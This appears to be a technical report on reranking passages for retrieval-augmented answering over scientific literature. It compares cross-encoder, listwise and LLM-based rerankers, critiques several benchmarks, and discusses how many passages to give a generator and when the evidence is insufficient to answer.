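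In a cross-encoder, "prevent" in the question can attend to "in hospital with" in one passage and "healthy" in the other. These words show whether people were already ill when they took the vitamin, and training can give them a large effect on the score. The model might give the treatment passage a logit of −2 and the prevention passage a logit of 3, which σ converts to 0.12 and 0.95. The limit that Weller and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because it concerns vectors computed separately for questions and documents.

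To train the model, developers give it pairs of questions and passages labeled relevant or irrelevant, and adjust it to lower the cross-entropy loss:

L = − Σ over relevant p of ln s(q, p) − Σ over irrelevant p of ln(1 − s(q, p))

The two scores above give a loss of 0.18. If the model swapped them, the loss would be 5.18, so training strongly discourages confident mistakes.

The method greatly improved web search when it appeared. The standard measure on MS MARCO is the average of 1/rank for the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten results. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), the best system before BERT reached 0.278 on the development questions. The larger of the two BERT cross-encoders in *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval* (2019) reached 0.365.

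### Why it runs only on candidates

A dense retriever can encode the whole collection in advance, but a cross-encoder's output depends on both the question and the passage. Each new question therefore requires a full run of the network for every passage the cross-encoder scores.

A transformer performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter and each token. The large version of BERT has 340 million parameters, so scoring 100 passages of 300 tokens takes about

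2 × 340,000,000 × 300 × 100 ≈ 2 × 10¹³ operations

Scoring all 234 million passages in OpenScholar's collection with the reranker would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, 2.34 million times as many as scoring 100 passages. Comparing the question's vector with every stored vector takes about 4 × 10¹¹. Reranking 100 passages therefore takes over 50 times as many operations as an exact vector search of the entire collection.

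*Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer research tool from Ai2 and reports running times for eight rerankers. OpenScholar's reranker took 0.14 seconds per question on a test set with an average of 93 passages per question. At that speed, scoring OpenScholar's whole collection would take about four days per question.

The computation needed for reranking rises in proportion to the number of candidates. Bhuyan and Deka (2026), in *KhyontekAl at CheckThat! 2026*, built a system that finds the scientific paper behind a social media post. They tried reranking 20, 30, 50, 70 and 100 candidates and found only small differences, with 50 slightly ahead. However, each post in their test had exactly one correct paper. A long candidate list can help more when a question draws on 40 trials. OpenScholar reranks about 100 to 1,000 passages per question.

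### Choosing a type of reranker

The cross-encoders described so far are pointwise, meaning they score each passage without reference to the others. They are simple to run, the order of the candidates doesn't affect the scores, and they allow a fixed cut-off. The biomedical system in *Beyond text* rescores 100 candidates with MedCPT, a cross-encoder for medical text, and discards any passage with a logit of 0 or below (a score of 0.5 or below). If no passage remains, that is a reason for the system to abstain.

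The training loss ignores the final ranking. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* notes that each example is scored separately, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better order among the top results. It also notes that the passages a model has to rerank differ from those in its training data.

Late interaction, the method behind the multi-vector retrievers described earlier, is much cheaper at the time of the question. ColBERT, the original model of this type, computes the score as

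s(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ·pⱼ

where qᵢ and pⱼ are the vectors of single tokens in the question and the passage. Matching a 20-token question with 100 passages takes about 150 million operations at 128 numbers per vector, plus a few billion to encode the question. That is thousands of times fewer than a cross-encoder needs. But the passage's vectors are still independent of the question, and the index is very large. Late interaction makes most sense where speed matters more than the last bit of accuracy, or where the token vectors already exist because the retriever uses them.

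Large language models can also act as pointwise rerankers. Qwen3-Reranker, an open model family from Alibaba, takes an instruction, the question and one passage, and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the passage meets the request. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". These models have the advantages of broad knowledge from pretraining and an instruction that users can change, for example to ask for randomized trials only. They are usually larger than BERT, so they need more compute to run.

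A listwise reranker sorts many passages at once. RankGPT, a widely used method, puts the question and a numbered list of passages into one prompt and has a language model return the numbers in order of relevance. The model can compare passages directly, which helps when several are relevant and only a few can go to the generator. But 100 passages come to about 30,000 tokens, and the result can change with their order in the prompt. A ranking also provides no cut-off for relevance, because some passage ranks first even if none are relevant.

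Some rerankers write out their reasoning before they rank. This is meant for questions where a passage's relevance isn't obvious from its wording, such as a question about colds whose answer is in a paper on immune cells. It can be slow, because a model that writes 500 tokens about each of 100 passages produces 50,000 tokens, more than the passages contain. *QReason* (2026) trained a more efficient reasoning reranker on examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

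*Re3Rank* (2026) has a small model state what information the question requires, then ranks the passages by the attention they receive. Its 4-billion-parameter version took 0.81 seconds per question. Two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna, produced rankings of similar quality but took 5.2 and 11.0 seconds to sort 50 candidates. The times aren't fully comparable, because Re3Rank processed questions in batches on local hardware and the OpenAI models ran over the internet. When the small model received a complete list of the required entities instead of writing its own, it ranked passages better than GPT-6-luna did. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in working out what information the question requires.

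### How current open models compare

Most tests of rerankers report nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top:

nDCG@10 = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ÷ the same sum for the best possible order

Here i runs from 1 to 10, and gᵢ is the relevance grade of the passage at rank i. If only one passage is relevant, the result is 1 when it ranks first, 0.63 when second and 0.29 when tenth.

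Singh and colleagues tested their eight cross-encoders on 2,426 questions. Some came from researchers and from online forums on computer science, mathematics and statistics, and a language model generated the rest. GPT-4o graded the passages from 0 to 3.

| Model | Parameters | Seconds per question | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mxbai-rerank-large-v1 | 435 million | 0.46 | 0.927 |
| mxbai-rerank-base-v1 | 184 million | 0.19 | 0.919 |
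| mxbai-rerank-base-v2 | 0.5 billion | 0.40 | 0.918 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 568 million | 0.14 | 0.913 |
| mxbai-rerank-large-v2 | 1.5 billion | 0.70 | 0.911 |
| mxbai-rerank-xsmall-v1 | 70 million | 0.11 | 0.911 |
| jina-reranker-v2-base | 278 million | 0.06 | 0.907 |
| OpenScholar's reranker | 568 million | 0.14 | 0.906 |

OpenScholar's reranker came last, although its developers had trained it specifically on scientific text. The result shows that a general-purpose model is a serious alternative, but not that training on science is useless, because the gaps are small and the test contained few questions like the one about vitamin D. Ai2 chose mxbai-rerank-large-v1 for its newer tool.

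Larger rerankers based on language models have since become common. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) used several to rerank the top 100 BM25 results. The table gives nDCG@10 as a percentage on four scientific and medical test sets. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, sorted lists without task-specific training.

| Model | SciFact | SciDocs | TREC-COVID | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 80.5 | 20.8 | 84.6 | 38.7 |
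| Qwen3-Reranker, 4 billion | 79.4 | 23.5 | 85.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-Reranker, 8 billion | 79.4 | 22.5 | 84.3 | 37.1 |

Doubling the size of Qwen3-Reranker brought no improvement on these sets. Training on relevance labels matters far more, especially for small models. In *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026), the ordinary 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 14.2% on SciFact, and the version trained as a reranker scored 76.6%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of training raised the score only from 73.3% to 79.9%. Across all ten test sets, the small reranker averaged 56.1%, almost the same as a Qwen model 45 times its size that had not been trained as a reranker.

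Ranking passages as a list (listwise) seems to work better than scoring them one at a time (pointwise), at least with the same underlying model. *DecisionRank* (2026) reports that the listwise version of DirectRank averaged 56.1 over seven test sets and the pointwise version 52.8, both using Qwen3-8B. The same comparison gives further evidence that increasing model size has limited value. ERank, another pointwise method, averaged 54.1 with 4 billion parameters and 53.9 with 32 billion.

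Questions that need reasoning remain difficult for rerankers. On BRIGHT, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an average nDCG@10 of 28.4% for Qwen3-Reranker-4B, 27.9% for the 8-billion version, 24.0% for Jina Reranker v3 and 18.7% for Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B. The order depends partly on the relevance labels. When a large Qwen model's judgments replaced the benchmark's own labels, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B scored 54.7% and Jina Reranker v3 scored 54.4%. A Qwen judge may score rerankers from its own family higher, so this result doesn't establish which of the two is better.

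General language models don't automatically do better on such questions. In *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026), RankGPT averaged 18.2% on BRIGHT with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 18.8% with a 235-billion-parameter one, reranking BM25 candidates in both cases. *QReason* used a stronger retriever and questions that GPT-4 had rewritten, so differences in BRIGHT scores between papers often reflect the candidates as well as the rerankers.

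A reranker can make the order worse. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) compares models on 13 test sets from BEIR, a collection that includes SciFact. The first-stage retriever averaged 54.1%, but only 48.1% after Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B reordered its results. The 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions raised the average to 59.9% and 61.8%, and Querit's own 4-billion-parameter model scored about half a point higher than the 8-billion version. A small reranker that improves on BM25 may therefore harm the results of a good dense retriever, so developers should always compare the reranked order with the original one.

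When models have similar scores, the amount of computation they need can decide between them. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) proposes dividing a model's ranking score by the number of operations it needs per question, in units of 10¹⁵, which makes the comparison independent of hardware. For 100 passages of 300 tokens, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B needs about 0.036 units and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.48. Their SciFact scores of 0.766 and 0.799 then become 21 and 1.7. The measure strongly favors models that need less computation, since even a perfect ranking from the 8-billion version would reach only 2.1. For a medical question, though, a few extra points of accuracy may easily be worth an extra fraction of a second.

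### How OpenScholar trained its reranker

Asai and colleagues started from BGE-reranker-large, a general-purpose cross-encoder, and adapted it to science without any human labels. They used Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to produce the training data:

1. Llama generated questions based on abstracts from the paper collection. An abstract about a vitamin D trial in nursing homes might lead to the question "Does daily vitamin D reduce respiratory infections in older adults?"
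2. A search retrieved the top ten passages for each question.
3. Llama graded the relevance of each passage from 1 to 5.
4. Passages graded 4 or 5 became positive examples, and those graded 1 or 2 became negative examples. The team discarded passages graded 3.
5. The team trained the cross-encoder on these examples for five passes through the data.

The top ten results supply the distractors needed for training, such as the treatment passage above. Discarding the middle grade removes the passages with the least certain labels, and it also means the model never trains on partly relevant passages, such as a bone health trial that recorded infections as a side result.

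The reranker can also learn Llama's mistakes. If Llama gives the treatment passage a 4, the cross-encoder learns to confuse treatment with prevention. Such errors are probably not rare. When Singh and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label passages for their own system, its labels agreed with human judgments 80% of the time on a sample of 100 questions. The generated questions may also be neater than the ones people ask, since they come from well-written abstracts.

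Before picking the final passages, OpenScholar also limits each paper to three passages, so that one long trial report can't fill most of the ten places. It then adds a weight for citation counts, which favors established papers over new ones. Both adjustments are optional in the published code. In their instructions, Asai and colleagues turn them on for the full pipeline but not in the basic reranking command.

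One adaptation of OpenScholar's code, posted on Hugging Face by another developer, applies the weight by dividing each paper's citation count by the highest count among the candidates and adding the result to the reranker's score. Suppose a new trial has a score of 2.0 and 40 citations, and an older one has a score of 1.5 and 2,000 citations, the most of any candidate. Their totals are 2.02 and 2.5, so the older trial ranks higher despite its lower score from the reranker.

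The same code can add the paper's abstract to each passage before scoring, which helps when the passage doesn't mention vitamin D. But a 250-word abstract and a 250-word passage total roughly 650 tokens. OpenScholar's reranker belongs to the XLM-RoBERTa family, according to OpenSciLM's *OpenScholar_Reranker*, and these models accept only about 512 tokens. The end of the passage may be cut off, along with any result in it.

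A limit per paper doesn't prevent different papers from repeating the same finding. The system in *Beyond text* addresses this with maximal marginal relevance, which selects passages one by one according to

0.6 × relevance − 0.4 × similarity to the closest passage already selected

A passage with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.16. One with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.30, so the system selects it first. Penalizing similarity adds variety, but it can also remove independent trials that reached the same result, and agreement between trials is important evidence in medicine.

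All of these scores measure whether a passage is relevant to the question, not whether it is true, because the labels record only relevance. A cross-encoder can therefore give a score of 0.95 to a flawed trial, a retracted paper or a passage with a false number. *SciRerankBench* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2025) includes passages with deliberately altered facts for this reason. If faulty text extraction has turned 25 µg of vitamin D into 25 mg, the passage is still about preventing infections, so the reranker may score it just as highly.

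## Whether reranking improves answers on scientific text

Most of the scores in the previous section measure how well the passages are ordered. A better order doesn't guarantee a better answer, because the generator may receive the necessary information even without reranking, or may use a good passage poorly. The direct test is to run the same system with and without the reranker and compare the answers.

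### OpenScholar without its reranker

In their 2024 preprint, Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on 100 computer science questions, switching off one component at a time. They used either their own 8-billion-parameter model or OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator. Citation F1 combines citation recall and citation precision into one score out of 100.

| Version | Correctness (8B) | Citation F1 (8B) | Correctness (GPT-4o) | Citation F1 (GPT-4o) |
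|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| No reranker | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| No self-feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| No citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |

Removing the reranker cut citation F1 by about 40% with both generators, more than removing any other component did. Correctness fell less, by 3% with the 8B model and 9% with GPT-4o.

The main reason is probably that correctness depends less on the passages. An OpenAI model graded each answer, basing 60% of the score on points that experts had listed in advance and 40% on general qualities such as length and expertise. A generator can make many of these points from memory. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.9 for correctness and GPT-4o 45.0, while their citation F1 scores were 0 and 0.1. Asai and colleagues also note that the experts' lists often asked for background, which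 language models write well unaided.

A citation can succeed only if one of the ten passages supports the sentence. Suppose the generator learned the result of a large vitamin D trial in training, but the passages it receives are about bone fractures and hospital patients. It can still state the result correctly, but it has to either leave the sentence uncited, which lowers citation recall, or cite a passage that doesn't support it, which lowers both recall and precision. In both cases, the reader can't use the citations to check the result.

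With only 100 questions, the 1.7-point drop in correctness could be chance, but the drops in citation F1 are much too large for that. They may still overstate what a reranker would add to a system with one good retriever, because OpenScholar also relies on its reranker to merge candidates from its three sources.

Without its reranker, OpenScholar did worse on citations than ordinary one-step retrieval, even with self-feedback and citation checks. Using GPT-4o, it reached a citation F1 of 22.9, compared with 31.1 for one-step retrieval.

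### Which distractors cause trouble

Chen and colleagues designed SciRerankBench to compare rerankers under more controlled conditions. Small language models wrote questions from abstracts in biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and earth science. Each question comes with 100 candidate passages, and the reranker picks ten for the generator. Three of the settings contain different kinds of unhelpful passages:

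- **Noise:** five relevant passages and 95 random ones from other fields.
- **Misleading similarity:** 90 ordinary candidates and ten passages that share the question's vocabulary but don't answer it.
- **Counterfactual:** 90 ordinary candidates and ten passages in which a language model has replaced numbers, names or causes with wrong ones.

The team tested 13 rerankers with 11 generators. It scored each answer by the share of the reference answer's words that it contained.

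Most rerankers handled random noise easily, placing nearly all the relevant passages in the top ten. They differed more on misleading passages. With a large Qwen model as the generator, answers written from the BGE cross-encoder's selection contained 50% to 55% of the expected words, depending on the subject, compared with about 44% to 46% for SPLADE, which matches weighted keywords. Without planted distractors, both rerankers scored a little over 60%. Reading the question and passage together, as the cross-encoder does, therefore helped most where the passages were hard to tell apart, as with vitamin D trials on treatment and prevention.

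Chen and colleagues found that the mxbai cross-encoder did best in nearly all settings, but it took 10.96 seconds per question. BGE took about 3.5 seconds, the small MiniLM model 1.34 and SPLADE 0.49. RankGPT took 3.5 hours for 100 questions, so they left it out. These times depend heavily on the setup. Singh and colleagues, whose timings appear in the previous section, ran an mxbai model and a BGE model about 25 times faster on a similar number of passages. The ratio between the two models' times was almost the same in both tests, so it is a better guide than the times themselves.

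#### Good rankings with poor answers

Chen and colleagues report that answers were often worse after reranking than with retrieval alone, even though the rerankers put most of the relevant passages in the top ten. When they averaged results across all rerankers, however, reranking helped most generators, especially the InternLM and Qwen models, but added little for DeepSeek. These results suggest that the benefit varies greatly with the generator and the type of question.

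Two of the rerankers, LLM2Vec and Rearank, show that ranking quality and answer quality can be only loosely connected. LLM2Vec compares vectors from a language model, and Rearank has a language model reason about groups of passages.

| Test | LLM2Vec: recall at 10 | LLM2Vec: answer score | Rearank: recall at 10 | Rearank: answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, questions that need two papers | 86% | 34% | 70% | 50% |
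| Biology, misleading passages | 40% | 31% | 71% | 46% |
| Chemistry, misleading passages | 39% | 49% | 68% | 45% |

Better ranking coincided with better answers only in the second row. In chemistry, LLM2Vec retrieved far fewer of the relevant passages, yet the answers scored slightly higher.

Chen and colleagues blame the generators, which often fail to combine evidence from several passages. The test's design probably contributes too. In the noise setting, only five of the 100 candidates are relevant, so even a perfect reranker has to fill half of the top ten with irrelevant passages. A system that discards passages below a minimum score would avoid this. Counting shared words is also a crude way to grade answers, because "vitamin D reduced infections" and "vitamin D never reduced infections" share almost all their words.

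Many of the misleading passages used as distractors also seem to be wrong as well as irrelevant, since three annotators gave them only 2.08 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The passages are very short because the team kept only abstracts of 100 to 500 characters, and the team told the generators to leave out references. SciRerankBench therefore can't test whether reranking improves citations, which was its largest benefit in OpenScholar.

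### A reranker that reasons about the question

Several members of the SciRerankBench team later built a reranker designed to reject misleading passages. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEra*, use a large language model, Qwen-plus, in four steps:

1. The model describes the question's topic, main entities, type and expected answer. For the vitamin D question, it might record that the question is about cause and effect and needs a comparison of infection rates.
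2. It scores each of 30 retrieved passages from 0 to 1, with high scores reserved for direct evidence.
3. It discards passages that score below 0.8.
4. It condenses each remaining passage into one or two sentences for the generator.

The passage about hospital patients should fail at the second step, because it reports how long an infection lasted rather than how many people caught one.

To test DeepEra, the team had a language model write distractors and added them to the retrieved passages. The table shows results on the harder of two question sets. Answer recall is again the share of expected words that appear in the answer, and a language model scored answer quality.

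| Reranker | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in top three | Answer recall | Answer quality (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEra | 66.6% | 76.4% | 60.5% | 3.94 |
| mxbai | 62.6% | 83.2% | 53.5% | 3.55 |
| BGE | 59.4% | 82.6% | 53.4% | 3.40 |
| RankGPT | 50.0% | 70.1% | 52.9% | 3.84 |
| MiniLM | 34.2% | 58.6% | 51.4% | 3.20 |

DeepEra ranked the right passage first most often, but mxbai and BGE were more likely to have it in the top three. The top three matter more here because the generator receives up to five passages. The threshold of 0.8 may partly explain DeepEra's lower top-three rate, since it can remove the right passage.

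The answers seem to improve because of the summaries. When the team left out the fourth step, summarizing, the ranking hardly changed, but answer recall fell from 61.8% to 52.1%, about the same as with an ordinary reranker. BGE followed by the same summarizing step might do just as well, but the team didn't test this. Summaries can also introduce errors. If one turns "fewer infections in deficient adults" into "fewer infections in adults", the generator will repeat the error and cite a passage that doesn't support it.

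There are other reasons for caution:

- The distractors are artificial. One question asks how many mammal species a museum's collection contains, and the answer is over 720. A planted passage puts the figure at 400 to 500. This contradicts the right answer, whereas a typical distractor in a literature search is a true statement about something else.
- The generator was Llama 2, a model from 2023. Newer models may be harder to mislead, which would leave the reranker less to contribute.
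- Every version in the comparison used some reranker, so the test can't show whether reranking was better than the retriever's own order.
- BGE ranked the right passage first for 44.7% of the harder questions without planted distractors and 59.4% with them. Distractors shouldn't make the task easier, so the two groups of questions probably differ in other ways, and comparing them doesn't measure robustness.
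- DeepEra has higher precision and recall than BGE in the test with distractors but a lower F1, the score that combines the two. The appendix mentions "correcting answer F1 with random deviations" without explaining it, so the F1 scores are best ignored.

DeepEra takes 7.9 seconds per question, compared with about 30 for RankGPT. DeepEra is promising for questions where similar passages are the main problem, but the evidence for its ranking is weaker than for its summaries.

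### A negative result created by the labels

Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *SciRet* that reranking made search results much worse. They searched titles and abstracts from CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus papers, with BM25 and a dense retriever, and merged the two lists by reciprocal rank fusion. They then reordered the merged list with a MiniLM cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO web searches. Precision at 3, the share of the top three results that are relevant, fell from 100% to 52.7% in a sample of 1,000 papers and from 100% to 46.7% with 5,000 papers. They conclude that a reranker trained on web searches may transfer poorly to science.

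The score before reranking was perfect because the team counted the first three passages in the merged list as relevant and all others as irrelevant, without judging their actual relevance. The merged list therefore scores 100% by definition, and a reranker can only match that or do worse.

Suppose the merged list for the vitamin D question has a treatment trial first, a study of bone fractures second, and prevention trials third, sixth and ninth. A good reranker would move the three prevention trials to the top. Precision at 3 would then fall from 100% to 33% under SciRet's labels, whereas it would rise from 33% to 100% if a specialist had labeled the passages.

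SciRet's figures measure only how much the reranker changed the order. The reranker kept about half of the original top three results in the top three, and about 80% of them in the top ten.

The number of questions is in doubt too. Apurba and colleagues give it as 15, but precision at 1 would then be a multiple of 1/15, and the 62.0% they report for 5,000 papers isn't. It equals 31 out of 50, and their other precision figures also fit 50 questions.

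SciRet acknowledges that its labels favor the merged list and calls for independent ones, but still attributes the drop to the reranker. The reranker may be a poor choice for science, but SciRet doesn't provide evidence either way. A MiniLM model also did badly in the DeepEra test, and earlier results in this report show that a small reranker can worsen a good retriever's ranking.

A fair comparison of the retriever's order with the reranker's needs relevance labels that don't depend on either. As when measuring recall, a specialist can judge the pooled results. Here, the pool is the top ten passages from each order, shuffled, with nothing to show which system selected them or how high they ranked. A passage that only the reranker put in its top ten is then judged the same way as one that only the retriever did.

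### What happens with very long candidate lists

A longer candidate list contains more of the relevant passages, but it also gives the reranker more chances to make mistakes. In 2024, Mathew Jacob and colleagues reported in *Drowning in Documents* that rerankers improved results at first as the number of candidates grew, but then made them worse. Some rerankers gave high scores to passages with no apparent connection to the question.

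Reranking more candidates can make the right passage less likely to reach the top ten. Suppose a reranker has a 1% chance of scoring any given irrelevant passage above the right one. With 100 candidates, about one irrelevant passage ranks above it, so the right passage almost certainly stays in the top ten. With 1,000 candidates, about ten rank above it, and its chance of staying in the top ten falls to about 46%. The drop is usually smaller in practice, because passages far down the retriever's ranking tend to be easier to reject. But OpenScholar sometimes reranks as many as 1,000 candidates, so even a very low error rate matters.

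Longer lists can stop helping listwise rerankers after only a few dozen documents. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) tested lists of 10 to 50 documents on two sets of general questions. Answers generally improved with longer lists, but the gains leveled off or reversed after 30 documents on one set and 40 on the other. The paper suggests that most of the relevant documents were already in the list by then, and that the longer input made ranking harder.

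Splitting the list into overlapping groups keeps each input short but adds computation, because the model reads some documents more than once. According to *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026), a model that sorts 50 candidates in groups of 20, moving ten places at a time, reads each document 1.6 times on average. With 100 candidates, the average would be 1.8.

The limit on candidates for a pointwise cross-encoder depends on the model and the collection. As the previous section described, Bhuyan and Deka saw little difference between 20 and 100 candidates. They also found that the cross-encoder, after training on their task, did better alone than when its score was combined with the retriever's. Combining the scores might keep one mistaken score from raising an irrelevant passage, and a general-purpose reranker may benefit more from this, so it is worth testing.

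### Testing a reranker before adopting it

The evidence favors reranking for systems that cite their sources, but much of it comes from one ablation in computer science. A builder can repeat the essential comparison in a few days:

1. Collect about 150 questions from likely users. Use 50 to choose the settings and keep the other 100 for the final comparison, because settings tend to look best on the questions used to choose them. Bhuyan and Deka's average score fell from 0.586 on their development questions to 0.557 on hidden ones.
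2. Retrieve 300 candidates per question and save them. With a pointwise reranker, one run is enough to compare lists of 30, 100 and 300.
3. Have a specialist judge the pooled top ten passages for the 100 final questions, as described above. At 15 different passages per question and 30 seconds each, this takes about 12 hours. The sample should include questions with natural distractors, such as vitamin D trials that measured something other than infection.
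4. Generate one answer from the retriever's top ten and one from the reranker's. Keep the generator, the instructions and the number of passages the same. Check whether the citations support the sentences, and score correctness separately.
5. Average the differences in score question by question, as when comparing retrievers.

Suppose citation recall rises by 8 percentage points on average, and the change varies across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 questions, the standard error is 30/√100 = 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. The 8B model's loss in correctness was 1.7 points. With the same spread, it would take about 1,200 questions to distinguish a change of that size from zero.

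If the specialist prefers the reranker's passages but the answers don't improve, a different reranker probably won't help much, and it makes more sense to work on the generator first. The comparison is worth repeating whenever the retriever or generator changes, because a better retriever leaves less for the reranker to correct, and a better generator may be less affected by any unhelpful passages that remain.

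## Writing the answer from the top passages

Once the reranker has chosen the best passages, the generator uses them to write an answer. It can still miss a result that the passages contain, or answer a question that they don't settle. How often these errors happen depends on the model, the prompt, the number of passages, and whether the system can search again when evidence is missing.

### What conditioning on passages means

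A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens based on all the text it has received and written so far. Conditioning on passages means adding them to that text, which changes the probabilities but not the model's parameters. For example, "fewer" becomes more likely to follow "healthy adults who took vitamin D caught" if the input includes the prevention passage from the earlier example.

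The system that Lewis and colleagues built in 2020 read each passage separately and averaged the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ over the top k passages z of p(z | x) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and yᵢ is its i-th token. The weight p(z | x) is the retriever's score for passage z, converted to a probability. Suppose the prevention passage has a weight of 0.8 and the treatment passage 0.2. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.3 after reading the second, the overall probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Another version averaged at every token instead of once per answer, so different words could draw on different passages. In both versions the model read one passage at a time, so it couldn't compare trials from different passages.

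Current systems usually put all k passages, P, into one prompt:

p(y | x, P) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, P, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Attention can now connect the dose in one passage with the dose in another, and the model can cite each passage by its number.

Both formulas hold even if the model completely ignores the passages, in which case every probability is the same as it would be without them. Training and instructions make a model more likely to rely on the passages, but it can still write a sentence from memory and attach a passage number to it.

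### A prompt with numbered passages

A short prompt for the vitamin D question might look like this:

> Answer the question using only the passages below. After every sentence that reports a finding, name the passage that supports it, for example (Passage 2). If the passages do not settle the question, say so and explain what is missing.
>
> Question: Do vitamin D supplements prevent acute respiratory infections?
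>
> Passage 1: Adults in hospital with an acute respiratory infection received vitamin D or a placebo. The supplement did not shorten the infection.
>
> Passage 2: Healthy adults took 25 µg of vitamin D or a placebo every day from October to March. Fewer people in the vitamin D group caught an acute respiratory infection.

A good answer would report that one trial found fewer infections in healthy adults (Passage 2) and add that a single trial doesn't settle the question, especially for children. It wouldn't use Passage 1 as evidence against prevention, because everyone in that trial was already ill.

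The citation rule works better if it is specific. *SQuAI* (Besrour, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system for arXiv papers whose prompt requires at least one citation in every factual sentence and includes three examples of correct and incorrect citing. Explicit permission to abstain matters because, as Kalai and colleagues argue, the usual tests reward guessing. If the prompt also asks the model what information is missing when it abstains, the reply can serve as the next search query.

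### How many passages to include

If the generator gets too few passages, they may not include the evidence it needs, but if it gets too many, it has to find that evidence among distractors. A good reranker puts the most relevant passages first, so the passages added by raising k are increasingly likely to be distractors. Suppose eight of the top 25 passages are relevant: four in the top five, two in the next five and two in the last 15. Raising k from 5 to 10 adds two relevant passages and three distractors. Raising it from 10 to 25 adds two more relevant passages and 13 distractors.

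Asai and colleagues tested between 5 and 25 passages on their computer science questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five, but beyond ten both correctness and citations got worse, and its citation F1 fell as low as 10. Even 25 passages take up only about 8,000 of the 128,000 tokens the model accepts. OpenScholar's own 8B model, which is Llama 3.1 8B further trained on scientific questions, performed well with up to 20 passages. Llama 3.1 70B also handled long inputs better. Citation F1 declined somewhat for both models but stayed at about 40.

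These models date from 2024, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent open models as search agents, which decide for themselves what to search for and when to stop. With the keyword retriever SPLADE, gpt-oss-20b, which accepts about 131,000 tokens, ran out of space before answering 2% of the questions when each search returned passages of up to 250 words, and about 18% when it returned longer extracts. GLM-4.7-Flash, which accepts about 203,000 tokens, finished equally often with both. A larger limit therefore prevents this failure, but it doesn't guarantee that a model uses the 30th passage as well as the third. For a newer model, running the same questions with, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 passages is safer than adopting OpenScholar's setting.

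No single number of passages (k) works for every question. If 40 trials have tested vitamin D against respiratory infection, ten passages can cover at most a quarter of them. OpenScholar allows up to three passages per paper, so its ten could come from as few as four trials. A passage from a pooled analysis can make up for this. Otherwise the system needs more passages or more searches.

### When the passages can't settle the question

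A passage can be relevant without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. They are insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, a reader can infer that Ali lives in France.

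This check doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can run it before replying. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 115 difficult cases that people had labeled. The model agreed with the labels 93% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 87% without it. The margin of error on 115 cases is about five percentage points.

They then used this judge to sort the questions in three general test sets. Of these, MuSiQue has questions that require combining several facts, and 55.4% of them lacked sufficient passages. Allowing 6,000 tokens of text instead of 2,000 made the passages sufficient somewhat more often, but 10,000 tokens brought almost no further improvement. At OpenScholar's passage length, 6,000 tokens is about 20 passages.

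Supplying passages made models less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop in abstention is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. Gemini's 100% abstention without passages suggests that it treated that prompt as an instruction not to answer, so its drop probably exaggerates the effect. The results for questions with insufficient passages are more worrying. The leading models answered 35% to 62% of these correctly, and for the rest they tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. This implies that a typical model answered at least a fifth of these questions incorrectly. Claude abstained more than the others but gave fewer correct answers.

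The correct answers that models gave from insufficient passages came partly from memory and partly from luck, for example on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against abstaining every time the passages are insufficient. They combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's own estimate that its answer was right, and had the system abstain when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions it still answered by between 2% and 10%. Training models to reply "I don't know" was less successful, since the trained models still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

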